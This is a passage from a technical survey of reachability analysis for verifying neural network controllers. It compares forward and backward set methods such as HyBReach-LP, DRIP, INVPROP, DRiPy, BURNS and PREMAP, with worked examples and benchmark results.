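Requiring an empty backward set is strict because states inside the obstacle also count. The vector field points outward along the whole edge of the square. By a standard fixed-point argument, a continuous controller with this property must have zero velocity at some point inside, and a robot at that point stays in the obstacle. A network that imitates the field closely therefore cannot have an empty backward set, however well it avoids the obstacle from outside.

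Rober and colleagues prove a more useful stopping rule. If the one-step backward set lies inside the obstacle, every state that enters the obstacle is already in it, so no trajectory from outside can get in. The computation can stop after one step, and the proof holds for any horizon. More generally, it can stop once a backward set fits inside an earlier one. In their experiment with a quadrotor model with six state variables, the first backward set lay inside the obstacle, so the remaining five steps were unnecessary.

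Forward analysis has a similar shortcut. If one forward step proves that the system maps a region into itself, a trajectory that starts there never leaves. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) trained a controller for the double integrator until this condition held for a safe region made of two convex pieces. Training and verification together took 12.6 seconds.

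### Splitting the initial set

Cutting the initial square in two and analyzing the halves separately could solve this, but Rober and colleagues argue that the cut would have to follow the network's decision boundary exactly, which would be hard to do in practice.

For a continuous network, even a perfect cut would not be enough if the tool uses boxes. The upper half still contains, on its lower edge, the robot that moves slowly toward (−2, 0), as well as robots that pass above the obstacle. At step 8, a box that contains both (−2.13, 0) and (0.04, 4.54) also contains (−0.5, 0.5), which is inside the obstacle. A polytope with a slanted side might contain these states without overlapping the obstacle.

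The cut does not have to be perfect, though. Because the network is continuous and the horizon is finite, robots that start close enough together stay close for all nine steps. The exact forward sets keep some distance from the obstacle, so all the boxes will miss it if the cells are small enough.

The required cell size depends on how abruptly the network reverses its sideways push. Suppose the push changes from −0.47 to 0.47, the field's values at p_x = −5, across a strip 0.2 wide. Within the strip, distances across the axis then grow by a factor of about 5.7 per step, or roughly a thousandfold in four steps. A cell can therefore be only about 0.0002 wide if it is to stay within the strip for four steps. A uniform grid would need about 5,000 cells in that direction alone. A tool that repeatedly halves only the cells that fail would reach this width after 13 cuts. CLIPPER splits selectively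 in this way, but its twelve published benchmarks do not include this robot.

The reply is stronger for controllers whose output jumps, such as a collision-avoidance system that chooses between "left" and "right". Two states on opposite sides of the boundary between the two choices start moving apart immediately, no matter how small the cell around them is.

### Forward sets that are not convex

Exact forward methods that leave out the space between the two streams already existed, although both papers on the robot say that their authors knew of none. For example, the polyhedral marching method of 2021 yields a union of polytopes, and its pendulum model had 600 neurons and two inputs. Nine copies of the robot's network, one per step, together have 180 neurons and two inputs. An exact forward proof was therefore probably feasible, though perhaps slower than the backward one.

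A hybrid zonotope stores such a union as a single object. It is a zonotope in which some symbols can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations may link the symbols. For example,

x = 3b + a, with a in [−1, 1] and b equal to −1 or 1,

describes the two intervals [−4, −2] and [2, 4] without the gap between them. An ordinary zonotope would let b take every value from −1 to 1 and so fill the gap.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, compute exact forward sets in this form for ReLU controllers and linear dynamics. Whenever a neuron's input can have either sign, their algorithm splits the set at zero, flattens the negative part to zero, and joins the two parts with another binary symbol. To check safety, it solves one MILP per step to look for a point in both the forward set and the obstacle. The system is unsafe if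 such a point exists and safe at that step otherwise. A convex outer approximation cannot prove that the system is unsafe.

On a double integrator over two steps, they measured these times and errors, where the error is the relative excess size of the last set:

| Forward method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 0.03 s | 3.34 |
| Reach-LP with a split initial set | 2.30 s | 0.23 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 0.15 s | 0 |

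The exact method was faster than splitting here, but it may slow down because, in the worst case, the number of binary symbols doubles with every neuron that has to be cut. The robot's 20 neurons could then produce about a million symbols in one step. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this growth by representing the network's whole input-output relation as one hybrid zonotope with one binary symbol per neuron. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) uses the same idea to compute exact backward sets.

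Zhang and Xu also show how to shrink the representation by letting some binary symbols vary continuously. They prove that relaxing all of them gives the convex hull of the exact set, the smallest convex set that contains it. For the robot, the convex hull would fill in the horseshoe and overlap the obstacle again, so a tool would have to keep binary values for the symbols that separate the two streams.

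The experiments used the double integrator and a four-state model of lateral vehicle motion, and in neither do trajectories split around an obstacle. The claim that exact forward analysis would certify the robot therefore rests only on the mathematics.

### Experiments since 2025

Newer forward methods often still enclose the reachable states at each step in one simple shape. The forward part of FABRIC, published by Akinwande and colleagues in March 2026, computes a box at every step, so on its own it would presumably fail in the same way.

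Another approach is to change the controller. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) adds a term to the training objective that penalizes large computed forward sets. In a test where a unicycle drives past several obstacles to a goal, a policy trained with this penalty reached the goal in 24 steps, and none of its computed sets touched an obstacle. A policy trained differently also avoided the obstacles, but its computed sets were loose enough to overlap them. In a related comparison, a heavier penalty made the computed sets much tighter but barely changed the true sets. This training would probably also make a controller less likely to branch, since a convex set around two diverging streams is large. It does not help an analyst verify a network that someone else has already trained.

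*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) has an example similar to the robot that stops in front of the square. A safety filter steers a point around a circular obstacle, and several trajectories end at a stationary point on the obstacle's edge. The paper computes interval forward sets separately for different initial sets and does not attempt the branching case. Because of such stationary points, a safe controller may still fail the reach half of a reach-avoid specification. The ground-robot experiment checked only the avoid half, and a robot stuck at (−2, 0) would never reach a goal on the far side of the obstacle.

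### When the space between the branches is dangerous

Continuity kept the linearised robot safe because the states between the two streams slow down before they reach the obstacle. Rober and colleagues also tested a nonlinear version, in which the network outputs a speed and a heading and continuity creates a hazard.

The heading is encoded as an angle between 0 and 2π, where both ends mean "right". Behind the obstacle, the network should output an angle near 0 just above the axis and one near 2π just below it. Because the network is continuous, its output must pass through every angle in between, including π, which means "left". A robot in that narrow region turns around and drives back into the obstacle. The backward sets revealed this by extending to the right, away from the initial set. A robot starting on the left was still safe, and the backward method certified this for nine steps.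 Forward analysis from the same initial set would have given no reason to examine the region behind the obstacle.

If the angles ran from −π to π instead, the dangerous region would be on the left. The network's output would have to pass through 0, straight ahead, between "up and to the right" and "down and to the right", and nothing would force the speed to drop. Rober and colleagues conclude that the backward sets would then reach the initial set and that the system would be unsafe. The exact forward set would run through the obstacle, so forward analysis would be correct not to certify this robot. An overlap between two branches is therefore not always a false alarm.

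### Where backward analysis has the disadvantage

The ground robot suits backward analysis unusually well because its state is only its position and the obstacle is bounded in both coordinates. If the speed limit is 1 in each direction, no state outside the square from −2 to 2 can enter the obstacle in one step.

An obstacle does not limit speed in this way. Suppose a vehicle moves along a line at a constant speed v, so that its position p becomes p + v at each step. It starts with p between −5.5 and −4.5 and v between −0.1 and 0.1, and the obstacle covers positions from −1 to 1. The position range of the forward box grows by 0.1 on each side per step. After nine steps the position lies between −6.4 and −3.6, so the vehicle is safe.

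If the operating domain permits speeds up to 30 in either direction, the one-step backward box covers positions from −31 to 31 and every permitted speed. This box contains the whole initial set, so the proof fails at the first step. To prove safety over nine steps with backward boxes, the analyst would have to rule out speeds above about 0.39. The exact backward set after nine steps, |p + 9v| ≤ 1, is a thin slanted strip that misses the initial set. Here too the enclosing shape causes the failure, and a slanted polytope would avoid it.

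The quadrotor experiment shows how such limits can weaken a guarantee. Rober and colleagues define the target as a cube of positions and speeds between −1 and 1 in each direction. As written, the proof does not cover collisions at higher speeds, even though the controller can change the sideways speed by up to 2 in a single step. The simulated trajectories did miss the obstacle.

Backward sets can also branch when trajectories from separate regions merge before they reach the target. If two lanes join just before a stalled car, the car's backward set extends into both lanes, and a single box around it also covers the ground between them. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares its grid method with the toolbox NNV for a rover with an obstacle in its path. When run backward with one box per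 step, NNV produced more conservative sets than the grid method, which can represent sets of any shape.

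## Tighter and faster outer approximations of backward sets, 2022 to 2026

The first backward methods for continuous controls bounded the network over the whole backreachable set and relied on uniform grids to reduce the resulting error. Later methods are designed to produce tighter sets with fewer or simpler computations.

### HyBReach-LP

ReBReach-LP made its sets tighter by running the whole backward computation and then repeating it with better bounds. Rober and colleagues combined the two passes in an algorithm called HyBReach-LP. For each backward step, it does the following:

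1. It computes a box around the backreachable set from the control limits.
2. It divides this box into cells and runs CROWN on each one.
3. For each cell, it solves linear programs for the smallest and largest value of each state variable. The constraints cover this step and all later steps up to the target.
4. It encloses the results for all cells in one box, runs CROWN on that box, and stores the bounds for use in the programs for earlier steps.

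For the halving controller without disturbance and the target [−0.5, 0.5], the first step gives [−0.5, 2.83], the same as BReach-LP. In the second step, the network bounds for the earlier state still come from the large interval [−6.5, 8.83], but those for the later state come from [−0.5, 2.83]. The upper end of the two-step set is then 4.37, compared with 6.61 for BReach-LP, 2.75 for ReBReach-LP and a true value of 2.

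The algorithms ranked in the same order in a new run of the double-integrator test. The times in the second time column were measured with two shortcuts. One sets up the structure of the linear programs once and then changes only the numbers, and the other skips any program whose result cannot enlarge the box found so far.

| Algorithm | Time | Time with shortcuts | Error at the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
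| BReach-LP | 1.54 s | 0.86 s | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | 2.24 s | 0.84 s | 4.68 |
| ReBReach-LP | 3.41 s | 1.43 s | 2.97 |

With the shortcuts, HyBReach-LP is as fast as BReach-LP and has about a fifth of its error.

### Splitting only where it helps

Guided partitioning, from the same paper, avoids many grid cells far from the true backward set. It simulates random states from the backreachable box and draws a smaller box Q around those that reach the target. The final result must contain Q however tight the bounds on the network are, so partitioning inside Q is unnecessary.

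The algorithm then repeatedly splits the cell that extends furthest beyond Q. If this cell contains successful samples, the cut leaves all of them on one side. Otherwise, it halves the cell. The algorithm does not split a cell further if the linear constraints rule out reaching the target from it. It stops when it reaches a set number of cells or the cells become too small.

The samples only determine where to cut the backreachable box into cells. The cells still cover the whole box, so the result is a valid outer approximation even if the samples miss part of the true set.

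On the double integrator, guided partitioning took 2 seconds to reach the error that a uniform 100 × 100 grid would give. A uniform 12 × 12 grid took 5 seconds and was less precise. Even the 100 × 100 grid leaves some error, because the linear programs only require a trajectory to pass through the later boxes, and the corners of those boxes can lie outside the true set.

The difference is much larger for the quadrotor with six state variables. The model consists of three double integrators, one for each direction in space, and the controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The coarsest uniform grid that proved safety had five intervals per axis, or 15,625 cells. Over six steps, that makes 1,125,000 linear programs. Rober and colleagues measured the effect of each improvement on the running time:

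| Version of HyBReach-LP | Time |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 s |
| With reusable linear programs | 2,064 s |
| With skipping as well | 1,365 s |
| With guided partitioning as well | 28 s |

The guided version used at most 750 cells per step. It was 136 times as fast as the original, and guided partitioning alone accounted for a factor of 49. The number of cells needed depends on the shape of the controller's backward set, so 750 may not be enough for other controllers in six dimensions.

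### Mixed-integer programs for nonlinear dynamics

HyBReach-LP needs linear dynamics, since its optimisation problems would not otherwise be linear programs. For nonlinear systems, Rober and colleagues used MILPs in an algorithm they called BReach-MILP, which Akinwande and colleagues call HyBReach-MILP.

The algorithm first uses OVERT to enclose the nonlinear dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds over the whole operating domain. It uses these bounds and the control limits to compute a box around the backreachable set. It then runs OVERT again on this smaller box, adds an exact encoding of the network, and solves two MILPs per state variable to find the sides of the final box.

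In a test on the nonlinear ground robot, a symbolic computation after every third concrete step gave tighter approximations than concrete steps alone. The approximations still became looser further back in time, partly because the true sets became less rectangular.

Like BReach-LP, this method relies on the control limits to shrink the domain before it analyzes the network. If the limits are wide, the backreachable box may be almost as large as the operating domain. Akinwande and colleagues argue that tight limits are often hard to obtain.

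### DRIP: using each result as the next domain

*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) shrinks the domain without splitting it, a method called domain refinement. It first computes an outer approximation of the one-step backward set. It then bounds the network again over only this smaller set, computes a tighter approximation, and repeats. This is sound because every outer approximation contains the true set, so restricting the domain never removes a state that leads to the target.

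The halving controller shows how quickly this can work. The first round uses the backreachable set [−6.5, 6.5] and gives an upper end of 2.83. The next round bounds the ReLU over [−0.5, 2.83] instead:

ReLU(x) ≤ 0.85(x + 0.5).

The next state is therefore at least 0.575x − 0.2125. For it to lie in the target, this lower bound must be at most 0.5, which means x ≤ 1.24. Further rounds continue in the same way:

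| Round | Domain | Upper bound on ReLU(x) | New upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−6.5, 6.5] | 0.5(x + 6.5) | 2.83 |
| 2 | [−0.5, 2.83] | 0.85(x + 0.5) | 1.24 |
| 3 | [−0.5, 1.24] | 0.71(x + 0.5) | 1.05 |
| 4 | [−0.5, 1.05] | 0.68(x + 0.5) | 1.01 |

From the second round on, each round replaces an upper end h with (3h + 1)/(2h + 2). Close to the true value of 1, this reduces the error to about a quarter of its previous size. For comparison, dividing the original domain into five equal cells gave 1.10.

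Refinement converges to the exact set here because the upper bound on the ReLU equals the function at both ends of the domain, so the next round removes the upper end if it does not lead into the target. In general, refinement can stop making progress before it reaches the exact set. For example, if the true backward set consists of [−2, −1] and [1, 2], every interval that contains both also contains the gap between them, so no number of rounds will remove the gap.

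DRIP also replaces the boxes with polytopes. Suppose the target is {x : Ax ≤ b}, where each row of A describes one of its faces. Over the current domain, CROWN computes a matrix M and a vector n such that

Mx + n ≤ Ax′,

where x′ is the state that follows x. If x′ lies in the target, then Ax′ ≤ b and therefore Mx ≤ b − n. DRIP adds these inequalities to those that describe the current domain and obtains the next polytope without solving a linear program. The target's own faces determine the directions of the new faces, so the user does not have to choose them.

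To bound the network over a polytope, DRIP writes each state in the polytope as a weighted average of the corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A linear layer in front of the network turns the weights into a state, so CROWN can treat the weights as inputs. This avoids enclosing the polytope in a box, which would enlarge the domain again.

Everett and colleagues tested these changes separately on the double integrator over five steps. With boxes, refinement stopped helping after five rounds. With polytopes, five rounds gave almost exact sets for the first three steps, and bounding the network over the polytopes themselves also tightened the last two. The full method reduced the error at the final step 371-fold compared with BReach-LP, without splitting the domain and in a similar time of about 0.3 seconds.

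They also applied DRIP to the linearised ground robot. After 15 rounds, with the obstacle divided into four cells, the one-step backward set lay inside the obstacle. This proves that the robot is safe from every starting point outside the obstacle, for any number of steps, whereas BReach-LP had certified only one initial square.

Over longer horizons, the polytopes can have too many faces. Each round adds up to one face for every face of the target, and the polytope from one step becomes the target for the next. With two state variables and five rounds per step, the first polytope has at most 24 faces, the second 124, and the fifth 15,624. In higher dimensions, finding the corners can also be difficult, since their number can grow as a power of the number of faces. A variant called DRIP-HPoly avoids this difficulty by bounding the network over a box around the polytope. A tool could replace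 each polytope with a simpler shape between steps, but Everett and colleagues did not need to do this in their two experiments, both with only two state variables.

### Bounding every neuron from the output

DRIP uses the target to tighten the bounds on the network's inputs. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, use it to tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons as well. Their algorithm, INVPROP, merges the controller and the linear dynamics into one larger network f, which maps each state to the next. For a chosen direction c, it looks for a lower bound on

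min c·x subject to x ∈ D and Hf(x) + d ≤ 0,

where the last inequality means that the next state lies in the target. All states that lead to the target are then on one side of a plane perpendicular to c. Repeating this for several directions gives a polytope.

Standard bound propagation cannot use a constraint on the network's output. INVPROP moves the constraint into the objective by multiplying it by a vector γ of nonnegative numbers:

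min over x ∈ D of c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d).

For every state that leads to the target, the added term is zero or negative. The new minimum therefore cannot exceed the original one, so it is a valid lower bound for every γ ≥ 0. The algorithm searches for a good γ by gradient ascent on a GPU, without a linear-programming solver.

To bound x from above for the halving controller, INVPROP would minimise −x. On [−6.5, 6.5], the next state is at least 0.75x − 1.625, and for it to lie in the target, it must be at most 0.5. The objective becomes

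−x + γ(0.75x − 2.125).

With γ = 0, the target has no effect and the bound is x ≤ 6.5. With γ = 1, the bound is x ≤ 3.75. The best choice, γ = 4/3, gives x ≤ 2.83, the same bound as the linear program.

INVPROP tightens the bounds on each neuron's input in the same way. Tighter bounds in one layer can help tighten those in earlier and later layers, so the algorithm goes through the network repeatedly. The halving controller has only one neuron, whose input is x, so INVPROP is identical to domain refinement here and gives 2.83, 1.24 and 1.05. In a network with several layers, INVPROP can also tighten the bounds on neurons that DRIP bounds only through the input domain.

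On the double integrator, Kotha and colleagues computed backward sets up to ten steps before a small obstacle. They measured each outer approximation by its volume relative to the true set, which they estimated from a million samples:

| Method | Time | Volume relative to the true set |
|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP, with splitting | 42.9 s | 4,021 |
| INVPROP, without splitting | 17.9 s | 1.46 |

Part of this difference comes from the shapes, because INVPROP used 40 planes to bound the set while ReBReach-LP computes boxes. Repeatedly tightening the neuron bounds also contributed, and on its own reduced the volume of INVPROP's set by four orders of magnitude.

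For the quadrotor with six state variables, both methods computed boxes in the three position coordinates. ReBReach-LP with 15,625 cells took 662 seconds and returned a volume of 0.064, while INVPROP took 214 seconds and returned 0.0000249. Kotha and colleagues report a 257-fold reduction, but the ratio of the two volumes is about 2,570, so the paper presumably contains a misprint. HyBReach-LP with guided partitioning would have been a faster baseline. It had needed only 28 seconds to prove the quadrotor safe, although on a different computer and possibly with looser sets.

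The experiments do not establish how INVPROP compares with DRIP. Kotha and colleagues left DRIP out because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps, and they mention only preliminary tests in which INVPROP's bounds were tighter.

INVPROP's main limitation is that the time needed to refine all layers grows with the square of the number of layers, whereas the time for ordinary forward verification grows linearly. Ten steps of the double integrator form a network with 21 layers, compared with three for one step, so by the quadratic estimate they take about 49 times as much work. In high dimensions, INVPROP also needs many planes to approximate any shape more complicated than a box.

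A single convex polytope also fits a non-convex set poorly. The same paper illustrates this with a classifier whose preimage is not convex. An exact MILP took 1,562 seconds to find a convex approximation with 1.47 times the true volume, while INVPROP took 4 seconds to find one with 4.39 times the true volume. When INVPROP split the input region into four parts and kept the four results separate, it reached 1.14 times the true volume in 12 seconds, which is tighter than the exact convex solution. However, the method would need many more parts in higher dimensions.

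### Exact backward sets for linear systems

Hybrid zonotopes can represent a non-convex backward set without any such error. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) start from the graph of the controller, which is the set of all pairs of a state and the network's output at that state. For a ReLU network over a bounded domain, this graph consists of flat pieces, and a single hybrid zonotope can represent them all by using binary variables to select the piece. The backward set consists of the states in the pairs that the linear dynamics map into the target.

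Writing down the set does not require an optimisation solver, because restricting the pairs to those that reach the target only adds equations and symbols. As with exact forward sets, the difficult part is solving the MILP that checks whether the set contains an initial state. This MILP grows with every backward step. For the quadrotor controller, which has 40 hidden neurons, six steps would require up to 240 binary variables. Exactness depends on linear dynamics, because a finite collection of flat pieces cannot exactly represent a curved function such as a cosine. A nonlinear system would first need an approximation of its dynamics.

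### DRiPy: refinement for nonlinear dynamics

Akinwande and colleagues extended domain refinement to nonlinear systems in March 2026. Their algorithm, DRiPy, replaces CROWN with MILPs and the polyhedral enclosures that OvertPoly uses in the forward direction. Given a target X, an operating domain D, a maximum number of rounds K and a threshold α, it computes a one-step outer may-set as follows:

1. Encode the network over D as a MILP.
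2. Construct polyhedral enclosures of the dynamics over D.
3. For each state variable, minimise and maximise its current value over all states x in D and all disturbances in E for which the next state can lie in X.
4. Form a box from these values.
5. Replace D with this box. If the old volume exceeds the new one by a fraction of less than α, or if K rounds are complete, return the box. Otherwise go back to step 1.

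The experiments use K = 10 and α = 0.01, so refinement stops when the previous box is less than 1% larger than the new one. A system with six state variables needs 12 MILPs per round. The algorithm does not need control limits, because the first round can start from the operating domain.

Refinement helps DRiPy for a different reason than it helps DRIP. DRiPy encodes ReLU networks exactly, so it would find the true interval for the halving controller in the first round. Refinement improves its approximation of the dynamics, because line segments fit a curve more closely over a shorter interval.

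For several steps, DRiPy can either run the algorithm repeatedly, using each result as the next target, or put all the steps into one symbolic MILP. Refining the symbolic version requires a separate domain for each step. Suppose the halving controller has no disturbance, the obstacle is [5, 6] and the domain is [0, 30]. The states one step before the obstacle are [10, 12], and the states two steps before it are [20, 24]. If the next round used [20, 24] as the domain for both steps, it would exclude [10, 12], find no solution and wrongly report an empty set. The paper's two-step formula uses D for both domains, but the text also describes a version that uses the concrete set computed for each step, which avoids the problem.

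### Three benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP on three systems based on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. For each system, they trained a small, a medium and a large controller to imitate an optimizing controller.

TORA is a cart with four state variables, and its only nonlinear term is a sine. It runs for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the controllers have three hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons. The avoid set is a box around the origin that extends 0.2 in each direction.

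Unicycle is the simplified car described earlier, with controllers of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons.

Attitude models an aircraft as a rigid body with three variables for orientation and three for rotation rates. The dynamics contain products of up to three variables. The system runs for ten steps of 0.1 seconds, and its neural network controller has three hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons.

Each tool computed an outer approximation of the states five steps before the avoid set. These are the results for the small controllers:

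| Benchmark | Measure | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | time | 1.14 s | 1.63 s | 5.17 s |
| | volume | 0.144 | 0.167 | 0.0416 |
| Unicycle | time | 5,501 s | 61 s | 1,898 s |
| | volume | 1,840 | 151 | 40 |
| Attitude | time | 1,872 s | 78 s | 1,166 s |
| | volume | 373,000 | 25,700 | 125 |

On TORA, HyBReach-MILP was the fastest method, and its set was slightly smaller than DRiPy's unrefined set. HyBReach-MILP represents the nonlinear functions more precisely, which takes little time when there is only one sine. With refinement, DRiPy's set was 3.5 times smaller than the baseline's.

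On the harder systems, DRiPy was much faster even though its sets were smaller. With refinement, its set was 46 times smaller than that of the baseline, HyBReach-MILP, on Unicycle and about 2,980 times smaller on Attitude. HyBReach-MILP's set fills about 63% of the Attitude domain, which has a volume of 14³ × 6³, or 592,704, and so rules out little. The refined set fills about 0.02%.

In six dimensions, however, a 2,980-fold reduction in volume makes each side of the box only 3.8 times shorter on average. The baseline's box spans an average of about 93% of the domain along each axis, and the refined box still spans about 24%. That may be too wide to prove safety if the initial set is close to the obstacle.

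Refinement also increased DRiPy's running time 31-fold on the small Unicycle controller, although it was limited to ten rounds. The later rounds were therefore probably slower on average than the first, despite their smaller domains. The medium controller needed fewer rounds and took only 125 seconds. Controller size had little effect on the refined volumes, which were between 40 and 42 for all three Unicycle controllers and 125 for all three Attitude controllers.

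### How fair the comparison is

Time-outs account for part of the baseline's poor results. Each solver call was limited to 900 seconds, and HyBReach-MILP frequently reached that limit. The tool then used the best bound the solver had proved so far, which is valid but can be loose, so a time-out increases both the running time and the volume.

On Attitude, time-outs can explain only some of the difference. If the calls ran one after another, at most two could have reached the time limit within the total of 1,872 seconds. HyBReach-MILP also used a coarser approximation of the dynamics on this benchmark, because it would otherwise have timed out. The 2,980-fold difference therefore reflects what the tools achieved within the available time, rather than how precise their methods could be without a limit.

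HyBReach-MILP also needs control limits, which Akinwande and colleagues chose through a parameter search. Wider limits make its sets looser, but limits that are too narrow could exclude controls the network uses and make the sets invalid. DRiPy's results do not depend on this choice.

Neither tool had to prove a complete specification in this test, because five steps cover only half of Attitude's horizon, a quarter of TORA's, and one of the car's ten seconds.

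### What the operating domain leaves out

All these methods search only within a bounded region, and in DRiPy's first round the operating domain is the only limit on that search. A smaller domain gives tighter sets and faster computation, but the proof then depends on a stronger assumption about where the system can go.

In the March 2026 version of the FABRIC paper, the printed speed limit for the Unicycle domain is below the car's starting speed. If a tool used this domain, the car would pass the safety test with any controller, even one that drove straight into the obstacle. The avoid set includes speeds from −2 to 2, which suggests that the printed limit is a misprint. The comparison of volumes would still be meaningful if both tools searched the same region.

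The share of the domain that a set fills also depends on which speed range is correct. With the printed speeds of −1 to 1, HyBReach-MILP's Unicycle set fills about 25% of the domain. If speeds ranged from −2 to 2, the same volume would fill about 13%.

A domain that contains all the initial states is not enough if trajectories can leave it and return. For nonlinear systems, Rober and colleagues enforce physical limits, such as a maximum speed, by clipping the state in the model. They do not clip the state for linear systems because that would make the dynamics nonlinear. For linear systems, the assumption that trajectories do not leave the domain and return therefore needs a separate justification.

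One way to justify it is to show that a single forward step from any state in the domain stays inside it. This does not work for the car, because a car driving outward at the edge of the permitted area leaves the area in the next step, whatever the controller does. The analyst must then use forward analysis to show that the car never reaches such a state from its initial set.

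## Inner approximations of backward sets for proving that the goal is reached

Outer approximations are enough to verify the avoid part of the specification, but the reach part needs an inner approximation of the goal's must-set. This approximation may include only states from which the system reaches the goal under every disturbance.

### Why the goal is harder than the obstacle

An outer box can contain extra states without invalidating a safety proof, so a solver only has to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable. These values are not enough for an inner box, because every state in it must be certain to reach the goal, and states that lie between two such states may still fail to reach it.

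The tool therefore has to prove that a candidate set contains no failures. Forward analysis can do this. If an outer approximation of the states reachable from the candidate lies inside the goal, every state in the candidate arrives, whatever the disturbance does. Akinwande and colleagues write the task as an optimisation problem over candidate sets S:

maximise volume(S) subject to reach(S) ⊆ G and S ⊆ O.

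Here reach(S) is the outer forward approximation and O is an outer approximation of the goal's may-set. The may-set contains the must-set, so restricting the search to O excludes no must-set states. But testing each candidate requires a complete forward analysis, and the search may require many tests. If the forward sets are loose, the tool also rejects valid candidates and returns a smaller set than necessary.

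The sets shrink further when the analysis works backward one step at a time and uses each certified box as the next target. In the system that turns the plane by 45 degrees at every step, the largest axis-aligned square inside a turned unit square has sides of about 0.71. After eight steps, the computed square has sides of 1/16, although the true set is the unit square again. This is the wrapping effect, but here it shrinks the computed sets instead of enlarging them. Testing a candidate with a symbolic forward analysis over all eight steps would avoid it.

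### BURNS: measuring the distance to the nearest failure

In *BURNS*, Sidrane and Tumova (2026) start from a single successful state and compute the distance to the nearest failure. They adapted the idea from image classification, where verifiers look for the largest region around an image in which the label stays the same. They present their algorithm as the first to compute inner backward sets for neural feedback systems with nonlinear dynamics. The closed-form inner set of 2021 applied only to linear dynamics.

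For a set k steps before the goal, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws states from the operating domain, simulates k steps from each, and keeps a state c that ends in the goal.
2. It solves a MILP for the smallest ε such that some state x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε is not in the interior of the goal after k steps.
3. It adds the ball of radius ε around c to the inner set, then repeats the procedure with other successful states.

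Sidrane and Tumova measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so each ball is a box with equal sides. Their setting has no disturbance.

For the halving controller without disturbance and the target [−0.5, 0.5], the true one-step set is [−0.5, 1]. The boundary point nearest to c = 0.4 is 1, so the ball around c has radius 0.6 and covers [−0.2, 1]. A second ball around −0.2 has radius 0.3 and covers [−0.5, 0.1], so the two balls together cover the whole set.

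The MILP's piecewise-linear bounds on the nonlinear dynamics allow more successor states than the real system has. The extra successors can only bring the nearest failure closer and shrink the ball, so the result is still a valid inner set. However, the solver must prove a lower bound on ε, because if it stopped early and the tool used the nearest failure found so far, the ball might contain a closer one.

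BURNS checks a specification against the union of the balls for all steps up to the horizon, so different starting states can reach the goal at different times. Another MILP searches the starting set for a state outside every ball, and if there is none, the goal-reaching property holds. With n state variables, k steps and m balls per step, this MILP has 2nkm binary variables.

The experiment in the preprint, *BURNS* (2025), uses a robot in the plane that drives at constant speed while a small network chooses its heading. The goal is the rectangle [4, 6] × [6, 7], and the horizon is seven steps. Coverage is the share of the true backward set that lies in the computed one, estimated from 10,000 random samples per step:

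| Balls per step | Total time | Coverage, one step back | Coverage, seven steps back | Coverage, all steps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 min | 34% | 34% | 59% |
| 15 | 8.5 min | 85% | 64% | 88% |
| 25 | 13.2 min | 96% | 80% | 94% |

With 15 or 25 balls per step, BURNS proved that the robot reaches the goal from every state in a square with sides of 0.5. Five balls were not enough. The check itself took less than a tenth of a second. A second square failed the check at every setting. An inner approximation cannot prove that a square is unsafe, because the robot might reach the goal from states that the balls do not cover, so this result does not support the figure caption in the preprint that labels the second square unsafe.

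Each MILP covers all the steps between the current state and the goal, and the seventh and last step alone took about half of the total time. Sidrane and Tumova suggest combining concrete and symbolic steps for longer horizons.

### PREMAP: polytopes from linear bounds

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes inner and outer approximations of preimages for a network alone, without a controlled system. For a controller, a preimage might be the set of positions in which it steers left. If the dynamics are linear, they can be merged with the controller into one network, as in INVPROP, and the preimage of the goal is then the one-step backward set.

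The target is a polyhedron of outputs y that satisfy cᵢ·y + dᵢ ≥ 0 for each i. Over a region of inputs, linear relaxation gives an affine lower bound on each of these expressions:

aᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ cᵢ·f(x) + dᵢ.

Whenever the left side is at least 0, so is the right side. The inputs in the region that make every lower bound at least 0 therefore form a polytope inside the preimage. This polytope needs no separate forward test, because the bounds hold for every input in the region. Upper bounds give an outer approximation in the same way.

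Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that assigns each point of a 2 × 2 square to one of four parking lots. The true region for the first lot is the unit square, so along the line x₂ = 0.5 it ends at x₁ = 1. On that line, the inner polytope ends at about 0.84 because of one of the lower bounds, −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 ≥ 0, while the outer polytope extends to about 1.20.

PREMAP closes this gap by splitting the region and computing a polytope for each part. It uses random samples to estimate where the polytope and the true preimage differ most in volume, and splits that part next. It can cut a part in half along an input coordinate, or separate the inputs for which a chosen neuron is on from those for which it is off. The samples only guide the splitting, so the union of the inner polytopes is valid whenever the algorithm stops. PREMAP also adjusts the slopes of the lower bounds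 on the ReLUs to increase the estimated volume, whereas a standard verifier adjusts them to improve the worst-case output.

Splitting on neurons would help with the halving controller, for which many uniform grids missed part of the true set. Splitting on the sign of the neuron's input puts a boundary where the ReLU bends, so the two parts contribute [−0.5, 0] and [0, 1], whose union is the exact set.

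INVPROP computes only outer approximations, and Zhang and colleagues note that it does not extend directly to inner ones. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) improves PREMAP's choice of splits and makes certification practical for convolutional networks. Neither version of PREMAP models nonlinear dynamics or disturbances, so a tool for the car or the aircraft needs a different approach.

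### SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN

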